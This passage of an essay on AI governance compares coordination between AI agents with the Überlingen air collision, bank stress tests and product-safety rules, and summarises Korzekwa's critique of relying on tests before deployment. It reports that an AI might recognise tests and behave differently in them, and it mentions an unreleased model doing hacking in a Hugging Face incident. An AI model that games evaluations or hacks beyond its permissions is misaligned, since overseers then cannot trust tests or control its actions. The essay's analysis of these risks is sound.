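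The regulator would also need access to all the relevant parties, which even the Bank of England doesn't have. The Bank launched a second exercise, on private markets, in December 2025 and sent out the stress scenario the following June, according to its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). A Reuters report in the Miami Herald said more than 40 firms were taking part, including 17 alternative asset managers. The Bank doesn't regulate asset managers, so it had to rely on them to volunteer. An AI regulator would have even less access. The EU's AI Office receives reports on developers' models, but Birch holds the instructions that make its agent overreact.

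### What the Überlingen collision changed

Two aircraft could each have an excellent collision warning system and still collide if both systems told the pilots to climb. Regulators certify each type of aircraft separately, so preventing this required a common standard. The equipment, known as TCAS, exchanges signals with the equipment on nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

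*Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the American requirement for TCAS to a 1986 collision between an airliner and a private plane over Cerritos, California. Congress then made the system compulsory on some categories of aircraft. Developers had tested prototypes by flying aircraft towards each other in staged encounters. Authorities in several countries later evaluated TCAS in normal service, and a 1993 version incorporated changes based on their findings.

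The staged flights gave little opportunity for conflicts with air traffic controllers, the interaction that went wrong on 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo plane carrying two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working alone and moving between two screens. Maintenance had disabled a visual collision alert and the main telephone system, so a German controller who saw the danger couldn't reach Zurich.

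Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the DHL plane to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but the crew kept following the controller. Both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

TCAS had given the two crews compatible instructions, and the planes would not have collided if both crews had followed them. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller's instructions, while the DHL crew had been trained to put TCAS first. Investigators concluded that each crew had followed the procedures it had learned. The latex gloves went astray in the same way, because Birch's agent and Cedar's agent each did what its company had designed it to do.

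There had been a warning 17 months earlier, when two Japan Air Lines jets nearly collided. A controller mixed up their flight numbers and told one to descend. Its crew obeyed, although TCAS was instructing them to climb. The other crew also descended, following TCAS. A last-second dive avoided a collision but seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators' recommendations reached the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) a few weeks after Überlingen.

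ICAO adopted clearer procedures in March 2003, emphasising that pilots should follow TCAS and never manoeuvre against it. A new version of the system, published in 2008, could reverse its instructions in more situations, which helps if one crew does the opposite of what it was told. The FAA recommended that pilots' simulator training cover this kind of accident.

The Überlingen collision suggests that AI agents would need a shared rule about whose instructions take priority, as well as a common message format. Suppose a hospital marketplace sends an urgent recall of some gloves while a customer's instructions say to deliver them at once. If one developer trains its agents to obey the marketplace first and another trains its agents to obey the customer, the two agents could understand every message and still work against each other.

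Aviation had two advantages that AI companies lack. Its equipment changed slowly. Eleven years passed between the FAA's approval of the TCAS version in use at Überlingen and the publication of its successor, while Google released four models in seven weeks. Pilots also share the aim of not colliding, whereas Birch wants cheap gloves and Cedar wants to sell them for more. A common standard could help their agents exchange safety information, but agreeing on what counts as a bad outcome of the negotiation itself would be harder.

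### Whether product safety is a good model for AI

All of these rules owe a lot to accidents or crises. Regulators could learn from terfenadine and Überlingen because the harm, terrible as it was, left them time to change the rules. Learning about AI this way would be dangerous if the first serious failure could be far larger.

Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts makes a broader objection to borrowing from other industries. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, describes a common type of proposal in which a developer builds an AI, tests it, and then either deploys it or sends it back for more work. The argument against relying on this has two parts:

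- Nobody can yet reliably tell from a finished AI's behaviour in tests how it will behave in use.
- A sufficiently capable AI can do serious harm while its developer is still building or testing it.

Therefore, checking the finished product before deployment can't be the main protection against the largest risks.

Korzekwa supports the first premise with an example from a computer simulation of evolution. A researcher wanted to stop the simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI agent might also recognise a test and change its behaviour, so even a very good set of stand-in agents could give a falsely reassuring result.

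The second premise looks stronger now than it did in 2023. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face incident, so a pre-release check would have come too late or not at all.

Korzekwa's simple picture only partly fits drug regulation, because drug companies have to look for interactions well before approval. The M12 guideline recommends laboratory data on how the body breaks down a drug before trials in patients begin. Until the risks are clear, the company may have to exclude patients who take certain other medicines. Bank supervision fits the picture even less, since supervisors monitor a bank for as long as it operates. AI regulators could copy these features without adopting a single check before launch.

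Korzekwa claims no expertise in product safety law and accepts that such rules may be useful alongside others, especially early on. Korzekwa's main objections concern when developers test and how far anyone can trust the results. They apply to groups of models as much as to single models.
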